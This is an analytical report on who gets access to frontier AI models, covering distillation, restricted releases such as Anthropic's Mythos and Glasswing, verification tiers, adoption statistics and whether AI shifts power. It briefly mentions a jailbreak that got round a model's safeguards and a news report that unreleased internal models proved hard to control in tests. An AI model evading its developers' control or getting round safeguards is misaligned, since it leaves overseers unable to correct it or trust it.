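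These companies could also try to invent better methods or copy the leaders', but Epoch AI doubts that either would close the gap. The leaders have excellent researchers and more compute for experiments, and they can copy ideas too, especially from developers who publish their work. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, helps the followers more. About 4 billion tokens of output, which would cost $60,000 at K3's price, were enough to pass on much of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 could do. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on outputs from its Claude models, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, which would cost $1.5 million at the same price.

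Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is thin. The reduction was huge on one mathematics test and much smaller on a science test, and distilled models may do worse on untested tasks. A developer that uses distillation still has to build its own systems for learning by trial and error, and the leading developer can keep its best model private or offer it only to chosen customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a newsletter post on the open-model business, similarly expects that changes in access to distillation will not decide how far open models fall behind.

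All this makes distillation mainly a tool for companies that already have engineers and a data centre. It is much cheaper for a narrow task. A tenants' charity that wants a small model to sort letters by type of complaint might need only 10,000 worked examples. K3 could write these for $750, at 5,000 tokens each.

### What smaller models offer individuals

Distillation has helped people with ordinary computers more than these calculations suggest, because a company can do it once and publish the result. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek-R1 with versions of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models trained on its outputs. The memory figures below assume 4.25 bits per parameter, as in K3, and compressing the models that much might lower the scores a little.

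| Model | Memory for the weights | Mathematics (MATH) | Harder mathematics (AIME) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 356 GB | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 17 GB | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion | 7.4 GB | 93.9% | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion | 3.7 GB | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.8 GB | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter version fits easily on a 32-gigabyte card and keeps most of R1's ability. The smallest version would fit on a phone. It does respectably on the easier mathematics test but scores less than half as high as R1 on the other two tests. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match the teacher's full range of abilities. A 35-billion-parameter model, which a household card can hold, is 80 times smaller than K3.

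In return, the household gets privacy and a model that no company can withdraw. If the card generates 30 tokens a second all month, it produces nearly 80 million tokens, which would cost about $1,200 at K3's price. But the household still pays for the card and the electricity, and the tokens come from a weaker model.

This suits simple, repetitive work, such as sorting thousands of emails or transcribing council meetings. Interconnects predicts that open models in general will do best at repetitive work, and that closed ones will remain better for people who bring a new kind of problem every day. It also argues that most observers overlook how much people will use open models to run personal agents on their own machines.

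Small models are therefore the clearest case in which individuals own the AI they use. But these models are about a year behind the frontier, and their owners depend on large developers for newer models. A family can't distil K3 on a gaming computer, so it has to wait for a company like Alibaba to do something similar and give away the result. Alibaba publishes most of its models but already keeps its best ones closed.

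## Tracking who is admitted when a developer limits a release

Everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same files, but when a developer limits a release, someone has to choose which organisations get the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government all helped choose them in 2026. Most of their decisions came with dated announcements, so an outsider can work out fairly well who got what, and when.

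### From April to December 2026

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic didn't plan to offer the model to the public.

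Anthropic announced about 150 more Project Glasswing partners on 2 June. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they were based in more than 15 countries, and many supplied power, water, healthcare or communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

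A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

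The models became available again in stages. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day (Anthropic, 2026, *Redeploying Fable 5*).

OpenAI's restricted period was shorter. On 26 June the company gave GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model, to a small group of partners at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that there were around 20 partners. *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the general release followed on 9 July, in ChatGPT and through OpenAI's paid interface.

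In the autumn OpenAI (2026) rolled out GPT-6.1 Sol by subscription plan, starting with Pro customers. On 26 October it began adding the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra to its paid plans. Anthropic still has two versions. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, and on 6 October it began letting other people apply for access to Mythos. By early December the application programme also covered Mythos 5.2.

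### How many days each group waited

The Anthropic columns count from 7 April, and the OpenAI column counts from 26 June.

| Recipient | Mythos-class model in any form | With fewer cyber safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partner from April | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days if OpenAI's preview included it, otherwise 13 |
| Glasswing partner from 2 June | 56 days at the earliest | 56 days at the earliest | Same |
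| Another US firm | 63 days, then a 19-day break | 80 days if the government's June list added it, otherwise 182 | 13 days, unless OpenAI's preview included it |
| Another foreign firm | 63 days, then a 19-day break | 182 days at the earliest, if Anthropic accepts it | 13 days, unless OpenAI's preview included it |
| Ordinary subscriber | 63 days, then a 19-day break | 182 days for someone who does security work; no date for anyone else | 13 days |

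The 80-day wait may not apply to anyone. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was working to "restore their access", which suggests that most organisations on the June list were already partners. They had lost Mythos 5 for two weeks.

Foreign partners lost access to Mythos 5 for longer. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that every organisation on the 26 June list was American. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to include international partners, who therefore went without the model for at least 19 days. But the order didn't cover Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considers comparable to Mythos 5 or somewhat weaker, so a foreign partner that could go back to the older model may not have lost much.

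The zeros in the table leave out some early access. Many partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April. On 8 July, Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) quoted Pietro Schirano, who runs MagicPath AI, as saying he had been testing GPT-5.6 "for months". If so, he had access by early May, about two months before subscribers.

A developer's stated reason for a restriction doesn't reliably indicate how long it will last. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a public release of a Mythos-class model, but it released Fable 5 seven days later.

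### Telling a delay from a lasting difference

By September the delay between the restricted and public versions had disappeared, since Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on the same day. Subscribers had caught up with the partners for most purposes, but the versions still differ in what they will do, which a monitor who tracked only release dates would miss.

Separate AI systems, called classifiers, check requests to Fable 5. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. In Anthropic's tests, the cyber classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports an example from Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, in which a college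 student who wants help finding flaws in software would get an answer from Opus 4.8.

Anthropic says the classifiers act in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. A newsroom reading leaked contracts would probably never notice the classifiers. But the average can be this low even if the classifiers block nearly all the work of one profession. If 4% of all sessions were security or biology work and the classifiers acted in every one of them, the average could still be below 5%.

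How long the public waits therefore depends on the task. The public waited 63 days for a Mythos-class model that can analyse documents, but there is no planned end to the wait for one that builds working cyberattacks, because the safeguards are meant to prevent that use.

A lasting difference can still shrink or grow. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users could see about 60% fewer cyber interruptions per session. But the difference grew after the June shutdown, when Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 that also rejected more harmless programming requests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

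### Who chose, and who could apply

In April Anthropic chose the partners itself while it discussed the model with US officials. It looked for organisations whose software many others depend on. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme, but other organisations had no formal way to request access. They spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

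In June, Anthropic published a more precise test for choosing partners. A successful attack on a partner's code had to be potentially catastrophic, and for most partners Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet security requirements. This is a sensible way to decide whose code to fix first, but it favours organisations that many people depend on, which are usually large. A hospital serving a single town could not pass, though a nonprofit with nine staff could if it maintained a widely used encryption library.

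On 26 June the Commerce Department took over the choice of whom to admit. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the department's letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5, without a licence, to the organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees. Everyone else stayed under the controls. The department had considered "diversion risks", roughly the chance that the model would end up in the wrong hands, but it doesn't seem to have published criteria that an outsider could try to meet. In August, the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) warned that companies would avoid relying on American models if the government could limit them at any time based on "non-public requirements".

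Accounts of the GPT-5.6 preview differ on how much the government decided. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company told officials which partners were taking part. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that the government had to clear customers first, and The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that it approved them one by one. If these reports are right, officials could veto each recipient. OpenAI didn't name the recipients, so outsiders can't check whether they included a small firm or a charity. OpenAI also said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

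The rules that Anthropic introduced in October are much more open. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, building attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, though reviews take longer at present |
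| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Nonprofits and universities can apply as organisations. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can still get Red Team Access if it has existed for a year, employs at least two certified testers, and can show public information about its services and proof of recent work. It must also meet the tier's security requirements, which include background checks.

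Small firms and civil society can now apply, but some will find the terms awkward. For example, a charity that checks activists' phones for spyware would probably need a separate approval to do this work for other people, even though Defense Access covers malware analysis. Unless it had an exemption, the charity would also have to let Anthropic retain its data. An individual applicant has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a selfie. Someone who investigates her own government's spyware may not want an American company to have that record of her.

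In the October version of the programme's rules, Anthropic's reasons for refusing an organisation include its legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over access. This probably excludes companies in some countries altogether, but the rules don't name the countries, so foreign applicants may not know whether they are eligible. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, so the programme favours the state less than elite diffusion usually does.

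For Specialized Access, the US government helps Anthropic review every applicant. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier without new approval for current models, while newcomers go through an in-depth review with no deadline. An organisation that Anthropic picked in April therefore still has an advantage over a similar one it didn't pick.

### The case for admitting defenders first

People can benefit from a restricted model without using it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. These fixes make everyone who updates the browser safer.

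In a May update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. The company has an interest in reporting impressive numbers, but reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked some of its other findings. They examined 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical in a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, and confirmed about 91% as real and 62% as high or critical.

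Giving the model to defenders first makes sense only if attackers can't yet get a similar one. In this case the head start was useful but lasted only about five months, until the open-weight GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks too.

Open-source maintainers also have to fix the flaws once they're found. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to them, and they had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, and a serious flaw takes about two weeks to fix on average, so the share fixed was bound to rise. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

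This weakens the case for admitting more organisations that only look for flaws, but strengthens it for the people who write the repairs, since partners already use the model to write repairs too. Many of them are volunteers. In August Anthropic created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

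The defensive argument supports a short period of selective access better than a long one. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, the roughly 200 Glasswing partners were about one in a thousand of those who will need them.

### Access as a favour

An organisation that a developer has chosen to receive a model has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because access to their models can now decide which security companies do well. A company with access to Anthropic's Mythos may find flaws that its competitors can't. Its chief executive might hesitate to criticise Anthropic's safety record in public, even if nobody at Anthropic would retaliate.

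The June shutdown showed how quickly access can end. By Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and they lost it because of one US government letter that gave no details of the security concern. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says Anthropic believed the concern was a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. According to the company, the demonstration it had seen turned up only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Officials may have had better evidence than they shared, but the people who lost access had no way to judge whether the shutdown was justified.

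Anthropic also depends on the government's goodwill. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the government lifted the controls after Anthropic promised to report security risks and to work with it on releasing current and future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reinstate licensing.

Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier refused to let the government use its technology for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with the company. The security concern may fully explain the June order. But if an order can suddenly make a company's best product unavailable, the company has more to lose the next time it wants to refuse the government. This matters even to people who will never use Mythos, because a developer's refusal might be one of the few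 obstacles to a government that wants to misuse AI.

Somebody needs to be able to withdraw access if a partner's employee starts using the model to attack hospitals. They couldn't do that if he had the weights. The objection to this power is stronger when the developer publishes no grounds for its decision and nobody independent can review it.

By this standard, the October rules are an improvement. Applicants can see what evidence they need and can reapply seven days after a refusal. But Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, so it still judges its own cases. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually be best suited to run large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals, provided the government didn't control it.

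### Models that never leave the company

A developer can also admit nobody. In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, who told her that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

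An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that Anthropic's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. The spokesperson also said the company might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had already delayed some training of a recent model to improve security.

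With so many sources, the debate is almost certainly real, but Mills doesn't report that either company has decided to stop public releases. If one did, its insiders would have an indefinite head start, which the usual lag figures would not measure.

Some people see a compromise in which developers keep their strongest models in-house and sell outsiders products based on them, for business, science or mathematics. Anthropic's rules for Mythos already allow something similar on a small scale. An approved security firm can use the model on a customer's behalf, as long as the customer gets only the finished work and never prompts the model or sees its raw output.

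These customers get much of the practical benefit but can buy only the services someone chooses to sell. A developer might offer fraud detection to banks but not to reporters who suspect a bank of fraud. As a source of power, a purchased result should therefore count for less than even the lowest level of access to a model. If the developer used the same model for its own lobbying or strategy, buying its reports would do little to make outsiders as powerful as the developer.

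Keeping a dangerous model inside the company may still be the right decision. But that company's executives would then have a capability that no rival, court or newspaper could use, so a monitor should record this as concentrated access, whatever the reason.

### What to record for each release

A monitor can keep one file for each model and add to it whenever the terms change:

1. The date when staff first used the model, the date when each outside group got it, and any breaks. Fable 5's launch date alone would hide the 19 days when nobody outside Anthropic could use it.
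2. The recipients, with their countries and the kind of group each belongs to. If the developer withholds the names, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, the file should give the number and mark the rest as unknown.
3. Who proposed the recipients, who approved them and who could have said no.
4. A saved copy of the published criteria, because they change. In October Anthropic aimed to answer applications within seven business days, but by December it had a target of two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access.
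5. How many small firms, foreign bodies and civil society groups applied, how many got in and how long they waited. Only the developer has most of these figures, so the monitor will have to ask for them.
6. What the restricted version can do that the public version can't. The best evidence is a test of both on the same tasks, repeated whenever the safeguards change.
7. The conditions of use, such as price, identity checks, data retention, limits on the number of users and rules about working for others.
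8. Who can withdraw access, how much notice they must give, who hears appeals, and each occasion when somebody has actually lost access.
9. For a model that stays internal, how many employees can use it, what they use it for and which of its results the company sells.

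## Checking whether access turns into use and influence

An organisation that gets access to a model may never use it, or may use it only for minor tasks such as editing a newsletter. Either way, the organisation gains no influence over ministers. Someone judging whether AI is spreading power therefore has to track what people do with a model after they get access.

### From access to influence

Suppose a tenants' union suspects a large landlord of charging for repairs that never happened. The union *is able to use* a model if it can afford one that works in its members' language and will do the task. It *uses* the model once a volunteer asks it anything. It uses the model *for demanding work* if, for example, the model checks 300 service-charge bills against the contractors' invoices. It *gains influence* if the landlord then refunds the money, or does something else it wouldn't otherwise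 have done.

| Stage | Evidence that a group has reached it | How that evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Able to use a model | Price, terms, languages and a working device | The group may not know what the model could do for it |
| Uses it | Surveys or usage logs | One question a year can count as use |
| Uses it for demanding work | The tasks, the strength of the model and the quality of the results | Long sessions may produce nothing useful |
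| Gains influence | A decision that a powerful actor changed, and a reason to think AI made the difference | The actor might have changed it anyway |

Of the three stages, access, use and influence, only influence bears directly on power concentration. Most published data are about use, because companies can log it and pollsters can ask about it.

### How many people and firms use AI

The main American figures on AI use seem to contradict each other because each organisation collects them differently. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a regularly updated page of poll results, draws on web surveys of employed adults from a randomly recruited panel. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that one round in February 2026 covered 23,717 employees. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) gives results from a quarterly survey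 of adults. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) uses a nationally representative survey of businesses that runs every two weeks.

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates AI use from anonymised data that the company's own products send back, rather than from a survey, then adjusts for each country's devices, internet access and population. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives the second-quarter results.

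| Source | Who counts | What counts as use | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, August 2026 | Employees | Using AI at work a few times a year or more | 53% |
| Federal Reserve, November 2025 | Workers | Using generative AI for work | 41% |
| IT之家 on Microsoft's data, second quarter of 2026 | People aged 15 to 64 | Using any generative AI product in the quarter | 33% |
| U.S. Census Bureau, to 3 May 2026 | Firms | Using AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 19.8% |

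The Census figure is the lowest partly because it counts a two-person shop the same as a supermarket chain. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function around the turn of the year, but that those firms accounted for 32% of employment. Workers used AI for some task in 23% of firms, including some that had not adopted it themselves.

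Small firms are behind large ones in using AI. By the spring, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, against less than 20% of firms with four or fewer. Between December and May, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones. Poleg's dashboard of the same survey, *AI adoption by firm size*, shows a similar pattern in August, when roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI.

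The SBA Office of Advocacy's *New Advocacy Article Highlights Small Businesses Closing the AI Adoption Gap* (September 2025) had been more optimistic. But the office, which speaks for small businesses within the US government, counted every firm with fewer than 250 employees as small, so firms with 200 staff could account for much of the catching up. The Census Bureau was also asking a narrower question then, about AI used to produce goods or services.

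The size gap may exaggerate how many people in large firms use AI. A firm with 500 employees counts as using AI even if only its marketing department drafts adverts with a chatbot, while in a firm of two, at least half the staff must use it. Differences between industries are about as large as those between firm sizes. In the information sector, which includes publishing and software, 39.7% of firms use AI, compared with around 14% in retail.

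None of these figures separates out unions, newspapers or courts. The closest measure of people using AI for their own ends is the Federal Reserve's series on use outside work, which rose from 36% of adults in August 2024 to 50% in November 2025. Use at work rose only from 33% to 41% over the same period. This is an encouraging sign of broad diffusion, although the series also counts trivial uses, such as asking for a recipe.

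### Widespread use can be shallow

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in July 2026, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*, and more than 50 million paying subscribers, or roughly one for every eighteen users. Payment is a crude sign of serious use, because free users may do serious work, such as preparing a court case, and subscribers may use it only for trivial tasks. But Axios also reports that nearly half of American adults use chatbots, most commonly to look up basic information.

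Gallup's headline figure also includes many infrequent users. Of every 100 employees, 53 use AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 use it at least a few times a week and 16 use it daily. So about two-fifths of the people in the headline figure use it less than a few times a week. In May, 65% of employees in organisations that had introduced AI said it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation works.

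Kemp reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that the most common uses of AI at work are writing, research and problem-solving. Employees who use AI for coding and automation describe the largest gains.

Firms also usually use AI narrowly. The Census survey asks about 15 business functions, such as finance, marketing and human resources, and 57% of firms that have adopted AI use it in three or fewer. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI more broadly tended to perform better commercially, but AI may not be the cause, since a firm that is doing well has more money to experiment with. Only 2% of firms had reduced employment because of AI.

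AI companies can measure how much people use AI more closely than pollsters can. In the June report of its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) measured how many tokens different tasks consumed. In chat and Cowork, its products for general use, a typical explanation took about a fifth as many tokens as the median work conversation, while building an app took more than three times as many as that median. Someone building an app was therefore using at least fifteen times as much AI as someone asking for an explanation, but a survey would count each of them as one user.

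People used Opus, the most capable class of model in the comparison, in 54% of sessions in the programming tool Claude Code but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. They also handed over more of the work in Claude Code. When the output was a blog post or article, the median Claude Code session contained one human prompt, compared with 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork.

Tokens are still a poor measure of importance. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. A tenant who asks whether her eviction notice is valid may need only a paragraph. Anthropic's data also cover only its own customers, who are unusual. Only 12% of the people in its linked survey were women, and about 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees.

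People can move quickly from shallow to demanding use of AI when they have a reason to. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Other professions may not follow as fast, because mathematicians can judge whether an argument works and need little else to make use of the model.

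### When a technology arrives and how much people use it

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri drew a similar distinction for older technologies. They traced 25 technologies across more than 130 countries and two centuries, and estimated how long each took to arrive in a country and how intensively people there ended up using it. A later arrival shifts a country's curve of use over time to the right, while less intensive use shifts it down.

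They found that newer technologies reached poor countries much sooner than older ones had, which narrowed the lag behind rich countries, but that the gap in intensity of use had grown. They attribute a significant part of the divergence in incomes during the nineteenth century to late arrival, and the divergence during the twentieth to differences in intensity.

A technology can also spread unevenly within one country. By 1930, according to Axios, almost 90% of American urban homes had electricity but only about 10% of farms did. Utilities had little reason to run lines to scattered customers, and connecting the farms took a government agency and years of federal loans.

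Subscribers can often use a new AI model on the day of its release, so they differ mostly in how intensively they use it. Microsoft's figures cover part of this difference. At the end of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025*, 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. In the second quarter of 2026, the shares were 28.8% and 16.2%. The gap grew from 10.6 to 12.6 percentage points, which supports the company's description of a widening divide, but the ratio between the shares hardly changed, going from about 1.75 to 1.78.

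The company's measure can't show the kind of intensity that Comin and Mestieri studied, because it counts a person who asked one question in three months the same as one who runs agents all day. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the measure, reports that even basic use correlates strongly with GDP.

Claude's logs, which measure how much it is used, show the same pattern across countries. For the March report of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) examined a million conversations on its consumer website from one week in February and a million records from developers who connect Claude to their own software. After adjustment for population, the 20 countries that used Claude most accounted for 48% of use, up from 45% in the previous report. Within the United States, however, use became less concentrated, and the share of the ten heaviest-using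 states fell from 40% to 38%.

### Whether AI helps people who start behind

If AI helped weaker users most, equal access would narrow gaps by itself. An early test of this in Kenya was rather discouraging. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Nicholas Otis and colleagues ran a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners. They randomly gave some an AI mentor, which used GPT-4 and answered questions on WhatsApp, and gave the rest an ordinary business guide.

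On average, the mentor made no detectable difference to revenue or profit. Businesses that were already doing well improved by roughly 15 to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, but those that were doing badly ended up about 8 to 10% worse than similar businesses without the mentor. Both groups had asked it for advice. In an exploratory analysis of the messages, Otis and colleagues found that the struggling owners had brought harder problems. A woman whose food stall is losing money may need to know whether to move, borrow or close, and a chatbot without first-hand knowledge of local conditions can easily give her bad advice that sounds reasonable.

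*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, provides contrary evidence. They studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet. With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work.

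The two groups did different kinds of work, which probably explains much of the gap in their results. The support agents handled narrow questions with known answers, and the assistant had learned from the company's past conversations, so it could pass on what the best agents did. The Kenyan owners had to choose the problem, judge the advice and bear the consequences of any mistake. Influence over a government or a landlord usually depends on open-ended decisions like theirs. But GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may give struggling owners better advice.

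Even when AI makes weaker workers more productive, they may not gain power. The company chose the assistant and could have taken it away, and once a newcomer performs almost as well as a veteran, the veteran has less bargaining power. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in occupations that AI was likely to affect and linked their answers to official records. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use.

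Practice may also give early users a lasting advantage. Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow task, and 4 points after also adjusting for the model, the country and the type of use. But Anthropic used Claude to judge which conversations had succeeded, and people who got poor results may have given up before six months. If the advantage is real, a union that gets a model a year after the employer it faces will be worse at using it for a while.

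### Why equal tools can add unequal power

In *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, Timcke (2025) argues that people with more assets can outbid everyone else for influence over politics and the media. AI can add to this advantage even if everyone pays the same price for the same model, because users usually need more than the model itself.

Suppose a housing ministry wants to demolish an estate and the tenants' union there wants to stop it. Both use the same model to read documents. The number of documents each can make use of is

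*u* = min(*r*, *h*),

where *r* is the number it can read in a month and *h* is the number it holds. The union holds 300 letters, bills and survey reports, and its volunteers used to read 30 a month. The ministry holds 2 million tenancy and benefit records, and its officials used to read 4,000 a month. With AI, both can read everything they have. The union now uses ten times as many documents as before, and the ministry uses 500 times as many. AI has removed the limit on reading, so what each side holds is now the limit.

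An American housing case, though not about frontier AI, shows how valuable private data can be. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that landlords had given it confidential information about their leases and used the results to avoid competing with one another. RealPage disputed this and agreed to settle in November 2025. A tenants' group with the same software would have had only its own members' leases to enter.

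Legal authority makes an even larger difference, and no model gives the union powers comparable to the ministry's. The union may find that the ministry exaggerated the cost of repairing the estate, but somebody else has to act on that finding. If the ministry finds that forty tenants are behind with their rent, it can start proceedings against them, demand more records from landlords and banks, and eventually send bailiffs.

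Money and staff also matter. The ministry can afford to appeal if it loses in court, while the tenants may have to move out before the appeal begins. Somebody also has to check what the model wrote and answer letters. The ministry can assign ten people to this, while the union has a retired bookkeeper who is available one day a week. AI may eventually do much of this work, which would help the union more than the ministry. But it can't yet persuade frightened neighbours at a meeting to stick together.

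AI can also help the weaker side more. Suppose the dispute depends on a single 900-page planning file that the law requires the ministry to publish. The ministry's officials wrote it, so AI adds almost nothing for them. AI adds much more for the tenants, who could never have afforded a surveyor and a planning lawyer to go through the file. AI helps most when people previously lacked only analysis, which is more common where public records are open and courts have to answer anyone who files a claim.

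A judge should ask what was holding each side back before it had the model, as well as whether both sides have it.

### Cases in which people used AI against the powerful

A few people have won disputes with AI's help. NBC News reported in October 2025 that Lynn White, a tenant in Long Beach, California, had used ChatGPT and the AI search tool Perplexity to fight her eviction without a lawyer. She got it overturned on appeal and avoided tens of thousands of dollars in penalties and overdue rent. The same month, news outlets reported that Matt Rosenberg had used Claude to go through a $195,000 hospital bill for the last hours of his brother-in-law's life. Claude found charges that appeared to break billing rules, and the hospital eventually accepted about $33,000.

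Both cases fit the favourable version of the arithmetic, because White and Rosenberg already had the documents and mainly lacked expertise. White also had a court that had to rule, and Rosenberg could credibly threaten the hospital with bad publicity. But neither case shows that ordinary people gained influence over how landlords or hospitals behave in general.

In December 2023, The New York Times trained an AI tool to search satellite images of southern Gaza for bomb craters. Its reporters checked the results by hand and identified more than 200 craters consistent with 2,000-pound bombs in an area where Israel had told civilians to go for safety. In May 2024, the US government held back a shipment of these bombs to Israel. The investigation may have contributed to that decision, but officials were under pressure from many directions, and nobody can say whether they would have made it anyway.

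Unions have more often fought over the use of AI than used it in their own disputes. Hollywood's writers won limits on studios' use of AI in 2023 by striking for almost five months. They won because the studios needed scripts, and AI may weaken this older kind of leverage.

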